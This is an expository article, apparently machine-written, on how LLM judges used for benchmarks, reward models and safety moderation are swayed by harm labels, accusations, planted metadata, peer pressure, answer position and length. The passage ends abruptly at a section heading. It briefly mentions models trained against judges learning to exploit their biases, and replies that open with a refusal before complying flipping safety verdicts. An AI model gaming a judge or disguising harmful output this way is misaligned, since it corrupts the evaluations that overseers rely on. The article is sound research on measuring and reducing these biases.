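# Harm labels and accusatory framing as biases in LLM-as-judge evaluation

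## Language models as judges and how a bias in them is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since about 2023, developers have also used these models to grade the output of other models, because human raters are slow and expensive. A model in this role, called an LLM judge, receives a text and instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict. Researchers soon found that features unrelated to quality, such as the order or length of the answers, can shift these verdicts. A charge of harm could be another such feature. The verdict on the same answer may change when the answer comes with a warning, when another party labels it dangerous, or when a critic accuses its author of writing something offensive.

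*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the verdict as the model's output given the item under evaluation and its context. The context is often a fixed set of instructions, but it can also include earlier turns of a conversation. Nothing separates the item from the context, so any text in the context can influence the verdict, whether or not the evaluation's designer intended it to.

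The most visible use of LLM judges is in benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for comparing models. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used three well-known ones. MT-Bench has 80 two-part prompts, and a judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2, with 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard, with 500, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. Judges also supply the reward in training, where developers adjust a model to produce more of what the judge rates highly. The model can then pick up the judge's quirks. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, warn that it may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of writing better answers. In content moderation, a judge labels a post or a chatbot's reply safe or unsafe, and the platform acts on the label. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and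 a judge picks the winner.

### Three forms of verdict

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a white shirt. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers, one recommending cold water and salt and the other undiluted bleach, and returns "A", "B" or "tie". In scoring, it receives only the first answer and returns a helpfulness score, such as 7 out of 10. In binary safety labeling, it receives one answer and returns "safe" or "unsafe".

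A judge's scores can disagree with its choices in direct comparisons. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not choose the first when it compares them directly. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the paired answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher than the other. Yet the judges often named a winner when they compared the answers directly.

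A slight bias can decide a pairwise comparison, but a binary safe/unsafe label hides any bias too weak to change the label. The same warning could therefore appear to affect the same judge strongly in one experiment and not at all in another.

### What counts as a bias

The working definition of bias uses an experiment that changes one irrelevant feature while holding the judged content fixed. If the verdict changes systematically, the judge has a bias toward or against that feature.

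Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias in this sense from plain error. A judge makes an error if it prefers the answer "the square root of 36 is 7" because it fails to notice the mistake. It is biased if it prefers that answer only after someone adds an impressive citation. The distinction matters because a more capable model may stop making such errors but remain just as biased.

Measuring bias requires holding an answer's content fixed, which takes some care. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, a model that ranks its own answers above its competitors' may be favouring itself, or its answers may be better. The study's cleaner measure compares the score a model gives its own answer with the average score outside judges give that same answer. When a test alters answers, the safest method is to add text and leave the body identical. Rewriting is riskier, and *Inside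 the Unfair Judge* (2026) used human raters to check that its rewrites had not changed the answers' perceived quality.

Researchers also need to check whether a feature is irrelevant. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown headings and bullet points. On 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose markdown 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two human annotators chose it only 57 percent of the time, so any gain in readability leaves most of the judges' preference unexplained. Comparing judges with humans is the right check, though this sample is tiny.

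A judge that answers "safe" to everything can look unbiased because its verdict never changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore pairs alterations that preserve the meaning with others that change the correct verdict. A good judge should change its verdict in response to the second kind.

### Four rates and a noise floor

The simplest measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = verdicts that change after the alteration ÷ all items judged

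Measuring how often verdicts flip does not require correct answers. CALM, an earlier framework that catalogues twelve biases, also measures whether verdicts stay the same. When a judge gives scores, any change in the number counts as a flip, so the size of the change matters too. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the levels of a scoring guide from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5. On one benchmark, GPT-4o changed 23.6 percent of its scores, but the average change was only 0.29 points on a five-point scale.

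A flip rate has no direction. In pairwise comparison, the net win rate supplies one. The judge compares an answer with an altered copy of itself, and:

net win rate = (wins for the altered copy − wins for the original) ÷ all comparisons

The net win rate runs from −100 percent, where the original always wins, to +100 percent, where the altered copy always wins. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, used this measure to test safety judges. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that a preference for the answer shown first would not affect the score. They also ran a more realistic test, in which they altered all the answers from one of two competing models and measured how much its overall win rate changed. Apart from answer order, the features they tried generally had much smaller effects in that test. The net win rate on near-identical texts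 is therefore sensitive to bias, but a large value does not reliably predict a large shift in a leaderboard.

For binary safety labels there are two ways to be wrong:

false-alarm rate = benign texts judged unsafe ÷ all benign texts

miss rate = harmful texts judged safe ÷ all harmful texts

Calculating both rates requires ground truth, the reference labels that mark which texts are harmful. Human annotators usually provide these labels. The evidence of bias is the change in each rate between the original and altered inputs.

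A judge sometimes changes its verdict when given exactly the same input again, which complicates all four measures. How often it does so is its noise floor. Some of these changes come from the deliberate randomness with which models normally choose each word, which a setting called temperature controls. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully eliminate the changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran 11 judges at temperature zero and saw between 0 and 5.7 percent of votes change. They point to the way servers process requests in batches, which introduces tiny numerical differences that can change a close verdict.

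Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each, also at temperature zero. The chance that two runs disagreed on an item ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Disagreements can be concentrated in a small share of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in every run on seven-eighths of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on the remaining eighth any two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. An experimenter who tests borderline texts but estimates the noise from easy ones will mistake noise for bias.

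Published noise figures also need checking before they are compared. Yagubyan reports a mean flip rate of 13.6 percent over 50 runs at the default temperature, but defines it as the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. That share is lower than the chance that two runs disagree. If 14 percent of runs differ from the majority on an item, two runs will disagree about 24 percent of the time. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, which may have caused some of the instability. Majority votes over repeated runs reduce this noise, and on average 11 runs were enough to recover the 50-run verdict with 95 percent probability. However, neither repeating runs nor using several judges removes a bias that every vote shares.

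Noise can only raise a flip rate, whereas in a net win rate random choices tend to cancel out, though not completely. A judge that chose at random on 100 pairs would have a net win rate at least 20 points from zero about one time in twenty. The natural baseline is the same judge's result when it compares each text with an exact copy. False-alarm and miss rates also vary from run to run, so a change in them counts as evidence only if it is larger than the change between two runs on the unaltered texts.

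Zhou and colleagues introduced a measure that is especially likely to overstate a bias's net effect. It is the share of originally correct verdicts that turn wrong after an alteration, so it ignores wrong verdicts that turn right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the share was 10.2 percent, or 384 verdicts, but 291 wrong verdicts turned right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts turned wrong and 118 turned right. The researchers' own tests confirm that both imbalances are too large to be due to chance, but the net effect on Claude is far smaller than 10.2 percent suggests.

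In a hypothetical test, a judge labels 200 chatbot replies, 100 of which human annotators consider benign and 100 harmful. It then labels the same replies again with the sentence "A reviewer flagged this reply as dangerous" above each one. Twelve verdicts flip, a flip rate of 6 percent. The judge's noise floor is 2 percent, so about 4 flips would be expected without the added sentence. The other 8, or 4 percent of the replies, are the estimated effect of the sentence. If the true floor is 2 percent, 12 or more flips would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. If the floor were 6 percent, which is well within the range Ayyagari measured, 12 flips would be no evidence that the sentence had an effect.

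Suppose further that 10 of the 12 flips go from safe to unsafe, 5 among the benign replies and 5 among the harmful ones, and that the other 2, one in each group, go from unsafe to safe. If the judge started with 5 false alarms and 20 misses, its false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 9 percent and its miss rate falls from 20 to 16 percent. The judge is right about 175 of the 200 replies both times, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the sentence had any effect.

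### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the ground truth, and its robustness is how steady those verdicts stay when only an irrelevant feature changes. Most validation of judges measures accuracy, often with respectable results. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, six people checked a judge's labels on 90 replies and agreed with it 86.7 percent of the time, about as well as they agreed with one another. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that, on subjective tasks, well-prompted judges match or exceed the level of agreement among human raters.

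Raw agreement can flatter a judge, however. If 90 percent of the texts are safe, a judge that always says "safe" agrees with the annotators 90 percent of the time and misses every harmful text. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's guidance recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

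The judge that labels every item "safe" gets a kappa of zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement probably does not explain the whole gap. They put it near one third, which would give a kappa of about 0.78, and their agreement figure excludes items that humans called a tie.

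Correcting for chance still does not test for bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant illustrate this with a hypothetical test set in which 80 percent of the safe replies contain an apology such as "I am sorry". A judge that recognises harm and a judge that merely looks for apologies could both agree closely with the annotators, so agreement on this set would not distinguish them. The second judge would still fail on a harmful reply that opened with an apology.

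Judges with similar accuracy can differ in how often alterations to the answers make them err. Zhou and colleagues compared two reward models, judges that output a score for use in training, with almost identical accuracy on unaltered answers, 83.0 and 83.1 percent. Altering the answers turned 11.4 percent of one model's correct verdicts into wrong ones, and 23.3 percent of the other's. A judge that gives consistent verdicts can also be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but had the strongest preference for one answer position of all 21 judges.

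Agreement with human raters may not carry over to new material either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that their performance often fell close to chance on text from unfamiliar models and attacks. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that human ratings are biased too, so a gap between judge and rater can come from either. If annotators and judge both mark down any reply that mentions danger, their agreement will be high and will not reveal the bias.

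## What harm labels, warnings and accusations are, and when heeding them is an error

A claim that a response is harmful can take several forms, and the form affects how much weight the claim deserves. A *warning* comes from the response's author, as when a chatbot that recommends bleach for a stain adds that bleach gives off toxic gas when mixed with ammonia. A *harm label* is a verdict from outside the response, such as "unsafe", given without an argument. An *accusation* is a charge by a critic, a user or an opponent in a debate, with or without reasons.

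When a critic says only "this is offensive", the remark could be called a harm label or an accusation. "Accusation" is the better word, because the critic has a side in the dispute and that affects how much weight the charge deserves. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), an essay on how laypeople should choose between disagreeing experts, cites a review of cancer-drug research that shows how much interests can matter. Of the studies with nonprofit funding, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5 percent of those that drug companies paid for.

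Some labels have no visible speaker. Software often adds metadata to a judge's input, such as a revision number or the result of an earlier check. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) inserted a line giving a "prior score". *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models three similar past cases before each refund or claim decision, and each case ended in a line such as "Decision: DENY". A judge has no way to find out where such a line came from, but the line may have more influence if it looks official. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) attached endorsements of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The four frontier models tested were especially likely to follow an endorsement that appeared as the output of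 a lookup tool.

| Example | Source | Content | Target | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never mix this with ammonia." | The response's author | A caution | The advice | Warning |
| "I think this is unsafe." | Another reviewer | A bare verdict | The text | Harm label |
| "Status: flagged" | System metadata | A bare verdict | The text | Harm label |
| "This compares refugees to vermin." | An opponent | A reasoned charge | The text | Accusation |
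| "The author is a bigot." | An opponent | A bare verdict | The author | Accusation |

Tone is hard to place in the table because it need not assert anything. Someone who asks a judge "Is this reply dangerous?" instead of "Is this reply safe?" has made no claim about the reply. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) defines a framing effect as a change in a model's response when the evidence, and the fact it determines, stay the same. It separates a question that only names a possible answer ("Is this a courts question?") from one that also offers a premise ("based on the user asking how to file the action"). A model can be right to use the premise, which may be true and relevant, but naming an answer is not evidence for that answer. Likewise, an alarmed tone is no reason to change a safety verdict, but a judge can check a claim such as "this dose is ten times the maximum".

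### Hard cases

A reply that explains how to make a poisonous gas at home might end with "Warning: breathing this can kill you." The warning is true, but the recipe is dangerous with or without it, so the verdict should be "unsafe" either way. Judges sometimes let responsible-sounding language affect the verdict. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested replies that open with a refusal and then comply, and the refusal flipped 19.9 percent of verdicts. The figure fell to 1.7 percent when the judge had instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to grade only actionable harmful content.

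A warning, unlike an outside label, is part of the judged text and can change how harmful that text is. Cleaning advice with a warning about ammonia is safer than the same advice without it. A judge that scores the version with the warning higher is responding to a real difference, so an experimenter who adds a warning can't assume that the correct verdict stays the same.

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked judges whether "What's the best way to gut a fish?" was unsafe, after six simulated peers had said it was. Heeding the peers looks like an error, because everything that bears on the verdict is in the question and the peers give no sign of knowing more. But a label can also carry information about the rules. On a forum that bans all talk of killing animals, the "unsafe" label would be correct, and a judge unaware of the ban could learn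 of it from the label.

Past decisions can inform a judge in this way too. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a customer wants a refund for a game after 3 hours of play. The policy guarantees refunds only under 2 hours and leaves other requests to discretionary review. Earlier decisions are a sensible guide to how a company uses its discretion, so following them is not obviously a mistake. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six tries when the records showed all three past cases as denied, and in all six when the researchers changed the records to "APPROVE". However, one of the past cases involved an account banned for cheating, which loses the right to a refund under the policy, so a careful reader would have noticed that at least one of the recorded approvals broke the rules.

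Suppose an opponent in a debate calls an argument offensive and gives the reason that it compares refugees to vermin. The judge can check whether the argument makes that comparison. If it does, the reason is true whatever the opponent's motives, and if it doesn't, the charge fails. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, makes the general point that a listener who knows an argument in full, and can follow it, has very little left to learn from the speaker's authority. The authority still matters a little, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out.

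Even a true charge may be beside the point. If the judge has to decide which debater has the facts right, an offensive comparison does not settle it, whereas in a safety review it may settle everything. The same goes for charges against the author. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, a study of character attacks in US presidential debates, express the effect of such an attack as a product:

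acceptability of an argument = its logical standing × the speaker's credibility

In their model, credibility is either 1 or 0, so a successful attack on credibility defeats the argument without addressing its content. They do not treat every such attack as a fallacy, because its legitimacy depends on whether the charge is true and relevant to the claim. In safety judging, an attack on an author will usually be irrelevant, because a dangerous recipe is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. It is more likely to be relevant when the text relies on the author's word, as in "I'm a pharmacist, and this dose is fine."

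### How far a label should move a judge

A label from a competent reviewer is evidence, so a judge that takes some account of it is not necessarily biased. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the right amount. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of "unsafe" after the label = odds before it × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(label | unsafe) ÷ P(label | safe)

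Suppose a judge has read a text and puts the probability that it is unsafe at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a reviewer flags it. This reviewer flags 80 percent of unsafe texts and 20 percent of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The flag raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent, so the text is still more likely safe than unsafe.

Whether 31 percent is enough for a verdict of "unsafe" depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A platform that considers a miss four times as bad should flag anything above 20 percent, so a single label can rightly change the verdict. A changed verdict alone therefore does not prove that the judge gave the label too much weight.

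The starting probability also matters. The same flag would take a text from 50 percent to 80, but from 1 percent to only about 4. These changes are equal in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses this scale to measure how closely a model's stated confidence follows the user's opinion. Measuring in percentage points instead can make a judge look much more suggestible on borderline texts than on clear ones, even if the judge gives the label the same weight on both.

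With six flags, nearly everything depends on whether the reviewers judged separately. Six independent flags multiply the odds by 4 six times over, or 4,096, which takes the probability from 10 percent to 99.8. If five of the six reviewers merely copied the other one, the probability should stay at 31 percent. Goldman shows why by splitting the likelihood ratio for two agreeing people, X and Y. Applied to flags, it becomes:

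ratio for both flags = [P(X flags | unsafe) ÷ P(X flags | safe)] × [P(Y flags | X flags, unsafe) ÷ P(Y flags | X flags, safe)]

If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's flag multiplies the odds by 1. Someone who repeats 80 percent of X's flags, regardless of whether the text is safe, also adds no evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The example here stipulates blind copying, but real copiers may be selective. If careful reviewers repeat good flags and ignore bad ones, a repeated flag is better evidence than a solitary one.

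Real model reviewers fall somewhere between independence and copying. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

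By this measure, the nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger dependence between judges on safety data. Three frontier judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.60, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

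The formula measures how much averaging reduces error, not what a unanimous vote implies, so these figures cannot be put directly into Bayes' rule. Six reviewers with Kohli's correlation would count as about two effective votes, and two independent flags would raise a 10 percent probability of harm to 64 percent. But if the correlation arises because the six copy a single reviewer on 39 percent of texts and judge independently on the rest, six flags should raise the probability only to 40 percent, since unanimous flags on a safe text almost always come from copying.

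The worked example also tacitly assumes that the reviewer's 80 and 20 percent figures hold among texts that look to the judge like this one. A reviewer can be good overall and still add no information on questions about gutting fish, if the only flags on such questions are mistakes. A judge that has read and understood the whole text should therefore usually give a bare label less weight than the reviewer's general record suggests.

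### A test for calling the effect a bias

An effect of a harm label on a judge's verdicts counts as a bias if it meets four conditions:

1. The label adds no information to what the judge can read for itself.
2. The verdict moves toward the label.
3. The move exceeds both the noise floor and the effect of a neutral message of the same form.
4. The move is away from ground truth.

An experimenter can make a label uninformative by assigning it at random or attaching it to every item, since its likelihood ratio is then 1. Choosing a false label is not enough, because a mistaken flag from a reviewer who is usually right was still evidence when the judge saw it.

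The neutral message matters because any interruption can change a verdict. Hu and Qu's control had six peers who abstained. Asking the judges again with these peers present raised their average false-alarm rate from 36.4 to 56.5 percent, although no one had called anything unsafe. Measuring the label's effect from the judges' first verdicts would have wrongly included those 20 points. The control is imperfect because it differs from the real message in names, wording and length, not only in lacking a verdict. Peers with the same names who say "I have read this item" would be a closer match.

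A further comparison can separate the effect of an accusation's content from the effect of who makes it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for opinions. They asked models for probabilities with no outside opinion, with a third party's opinion and with the same opinion from the user. If the user's opinion shifts the answer further than the third party's does, they count the extra shift as sycophancy, or undue deference to the user, because the opinion is the same. The same method could be used to test a user's accusation.

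Checking against ground truth requires separate figures for benign and harmful texts, because a label that carries no information but pushes the judge toward "unsafe" will correct some misses by luck. In the earlier example of 200 replies, the sentence about a reviewer's flag was uninformative because it appeared above every reply. Overall accuracy did not change, but the sentence caused false alarms on the benign replies.

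There may be no agreed ground truth for offensive language, but Atwell and colleagues offer a method that doesn't need one. They ask the model for its prior probability and for how likely the evidence would be under each possibility, then compare its final answer with what Bayes' rule implies. They applied this method to moral judgments, among other tasks. It detects inconsistency but not false assumptions about the source, so a judge that assigns almost no probability to reviewers being wrong could follow every flag and still pass the test.

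### Is deferring to the label reasonable?

The condition that the label adds no information is open to the objection that the judge may have no way to detect this. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their prior scores at random but did not disclose this to the judge. The scores looked like genuine earlier assessments, so giving them some weight may have been sensible. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer is fairly assessed by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, an experimenter who presents random labels as real and then calls deference to them a bias is faulting the judge for lacking information it could not have obtained.

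Refusing to defer can also be a mistake. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer, which was correct in half the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21 percent of users' suggestions, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted only 27 percent of suggestions from a credible source, compared with Sonnet's 98 percent. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar resistance in 13 safety judges, which could learn from new information but rarely changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety departed from their priors.

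The best reply to the objection is that people use a judge for its independent reading. Kapetanovic and colleagues' standard is that the average score should be the same with and without the metadata. Even when it is reasonable for the judge to defer to a flag, doing so can make the whole system worse. Suppose a platform combines a reviewer's flag with the judge's estimate. The judge's own reading gives 10 percent, and adding the flag raises this to 31 percent. If the judge has already taken the flag into account and reports 31 percent, the platform will count the flag twice and arrive at 64 percent.

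This reply applies only when the judge is supposed to assess independently. If the judge's job is to review user complaints, ignoring them would be a mistake. The designer has to decide which job the judge has and state it in the instructions.

Reasonable deference also has limits. If a judge sees a 1 percent chance that the question about gutting a fish is unsafe, one flag from the reviewer in the worked example should raise that to 4 percent. Six independent flags should raise it to 98 percent, enough to justify a reversal. Under the partial copying described above, six flags should raise it only to about 6 percent. The peers in Hu and Qu's messages did not indicate whether they had judged separately, so the objection has some force there, but not enough to excuse complete trust.

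The cleanest experiment would tell the judge that the labels are random. Kapetanovic and colleagues came close by telling the judge to disregard the metadata. They tried this on one model and one scoring task, and it did not reduce the overall effect. It should have if the judge was following the earlier score only because that score seemed trustworthy.

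## Position and length effects

A harm label makes the judge's input longer and occupies a particular position in it, regardless of what the label means. Length and position effects are the two best-documented biases in LLM judges' verdicts.

### The swap test

To test for position bias, researchers have a judge compare the same two answers twice, reversing the order the second time. If the same answer wins both times, the verdict is consistent. If whichever answer comes first wins both times, position has decided the verdict. The flip rate after a swap counts all the inconsistent pairs, whichever position they favour, so Norman and colleagues also reported the size of the imbalance:

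position bias = | share of comparisons that the first answer wins − 0.5 |

A consistent pair gives each position one win, so only inconsistent pairs can move this figure from zero. The figure can still be zero when many pairs are inconsistent, as long as they favour the two positions equally often.

To separate position bias from noise, evaluators must also show the judge some pairs again in the same order. In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured repetition stability as well as consistency after a swap. Across 22 tasks, they found that position bias was not due to chance and varied considerably between judges and between tasks.

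Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, which produced 80 pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first on 65 percent of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46 percent and Claude-v1 on 24 percent. Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Claude was partly favouring the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, the share of pairs on which it favoured the first position fell from 75 to 11 percent.

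*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 and ChatGPT to judge answers to 80 questions from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot. The prompt told the judges not to let the order of the answers affect them, but swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 questions and ChatGPT's on 66. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5 percent of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5 percent when it came second.

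GPT-4 favoured the first answer in both studies. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, favoured the second answer in Wang and colleagues' test, but GPT-3.5 favoured the first in Zheng and colleagues', so the direction of the bias is not fixed for a given model. Wang and colleagues' prompt asked for a score for each answer, while Zheng and colleagues' asked for a winner.

### Why close pairs flip more often

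In a simple model of position bias, the judge adds a fixed bonus to the score of whichever answer comes first. If the bonus is 1 point on a ten-point scale, an answer that deserves 8 beats one that deserves 5 in either order, but an answer that deserves 7 beats one that deserves 6.5 only when it comes first. Swapping the order flips the verdict whenever the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus, so flips are more common among closely matched answers.

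The evidence fits this model. When Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with those of Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot, swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on only 4 of the 80 questions. Its verdicts were unstable when its scores for the two answers differed by a point or less, and fairly stable when they differed by three or more. Shi and colleagues found that the quality gap strongly affected position bias, while the length of the prompt's components affected it only weakly.

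Position bias depends on the quality gap that the judge can detect between two answers. Norman and colleagues ran swap tests on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The median flip rate rose from 9 percent on MT-Bench to 17 percent on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7 to 38 percent, but those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about two-fifths. These two were among the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini was among the least accurate. If a judge cannot tell which proof is correct, the two answers look equally good to it even when they differ greatly in quality.

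### Position bias in recent models

Position bias is smaller in many recent models but has not disappeared. In Norman and colleagues' tests of 21 judges on MT-Bench in early 2026, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A score of 0.192 means that one position won 69 percent of the comparisons. Small and cheap models generally did worse, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 0.013 compared with 0.083 for the more expensive GPT-5.4.

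*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found much higher inconsistency rates in three small models. Swapping the order of the answers changed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdict on 25 percent of pairs, Qwen3-4B's on 44 percent and Llama 3 8B's on 76 percent.

Soumik is more optimistic, calling position bias negligible because it was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 in five judges. However, the test was very easy because it used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. Zheng and colleagues' judges also called identical answers a tie every time, yet they changed their verdicts on 35 to 76 percent of pairs of similar answers when the answers were swapped.

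The preferred position still depends on the task. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. When *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare summaries, the same model chose the second summary in both orders on 273 pairs and the first on only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on one, though Norman and colleagues had measured a position bias of only 0.041 for Haiku on MT-Bench. A developer who validates a judge on chatbot answers can't assume the result holds for summaries, let alone for safety verdicts.

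Reasoning before answering may reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no position bias in models that reason at length first, such as DeepSeek V3.2 in its thinking mode, but strong bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. These tests used multiple-choice questions and sets of documents, not judging. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off to keep their judges comparable, and DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-highest position bias of the 21 judges. Together, the two results suggest that reasoning helps, but confirming this would require testing the same judge on the same pairs with reasoning on and off.

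The usual remedy for position bias is to run the comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only if an answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores from the two orders. They also asked the judge to explain its reasons before scoring, and sampled several explanations. With six samples in one order, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 60.9 percent of questions. With three samples in each order, also six in total, it agreed on 62.5 percent. Swapping the order treats both answers equally, but it can't help a judge that is unable to tell which answer is better.

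Position bias can still affect judges that score answers one at a time, because the instructions list the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies this bias and varies the order so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### Longer or more informative?

Zheng and colleagues also ran an early test of length bias. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the repetitive version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2.

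Long answers usually contain more examples, steps or caveats rather than repetition of this kind, so a judge that prefers them may be responding to the content. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises work that separates the effect of length from that of content and concludes that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. A correlation between length and winning is therefore weak evidence of bias.

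*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images, uses a measure that takes correctness into account:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

The score is positive if a judge favours longer answers, negative if it favours shorter ones, and zero if it chooses only on quality.

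Leaderboards need a different method because nobody knows in advance which answer is better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents one for AlpacaEval, whose designers had originally left length uncontrolled because human raters also preferred longer answers. The benchmark was easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model, scored 50 percent against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3 percent when the researchers told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9 percent when they told it to be concise.

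Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It first fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

length term = φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of that difference)

The model term represents the model's overall quality, and the instruction term accounts for differences in task difficulty. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on that model. The tanh function levels off at both ends, so an extra hundred words matter less when an answer is already much longer than the other answer. The second step sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate.

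Suppose a model has a 64 percent chance of winning on some instruction, which is log-odds of about 0.58. If the length term contributes 0.5 of this, removing it leaves log-odds of 0.08, or a chance of about 52 percent. In the actual test, this correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3 percent to 41.9–51.6 percent. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

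The method treats the whole contribution of length as illegitimate, so a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful detail loses some of the credit for that detail. It also creates a new opportunity for manipulation, because a developer could cut answers short wherever the model does badly, and the regression would attribute the losses to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by slightly penalising large values of φ.

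### Why the direction of length bias varies

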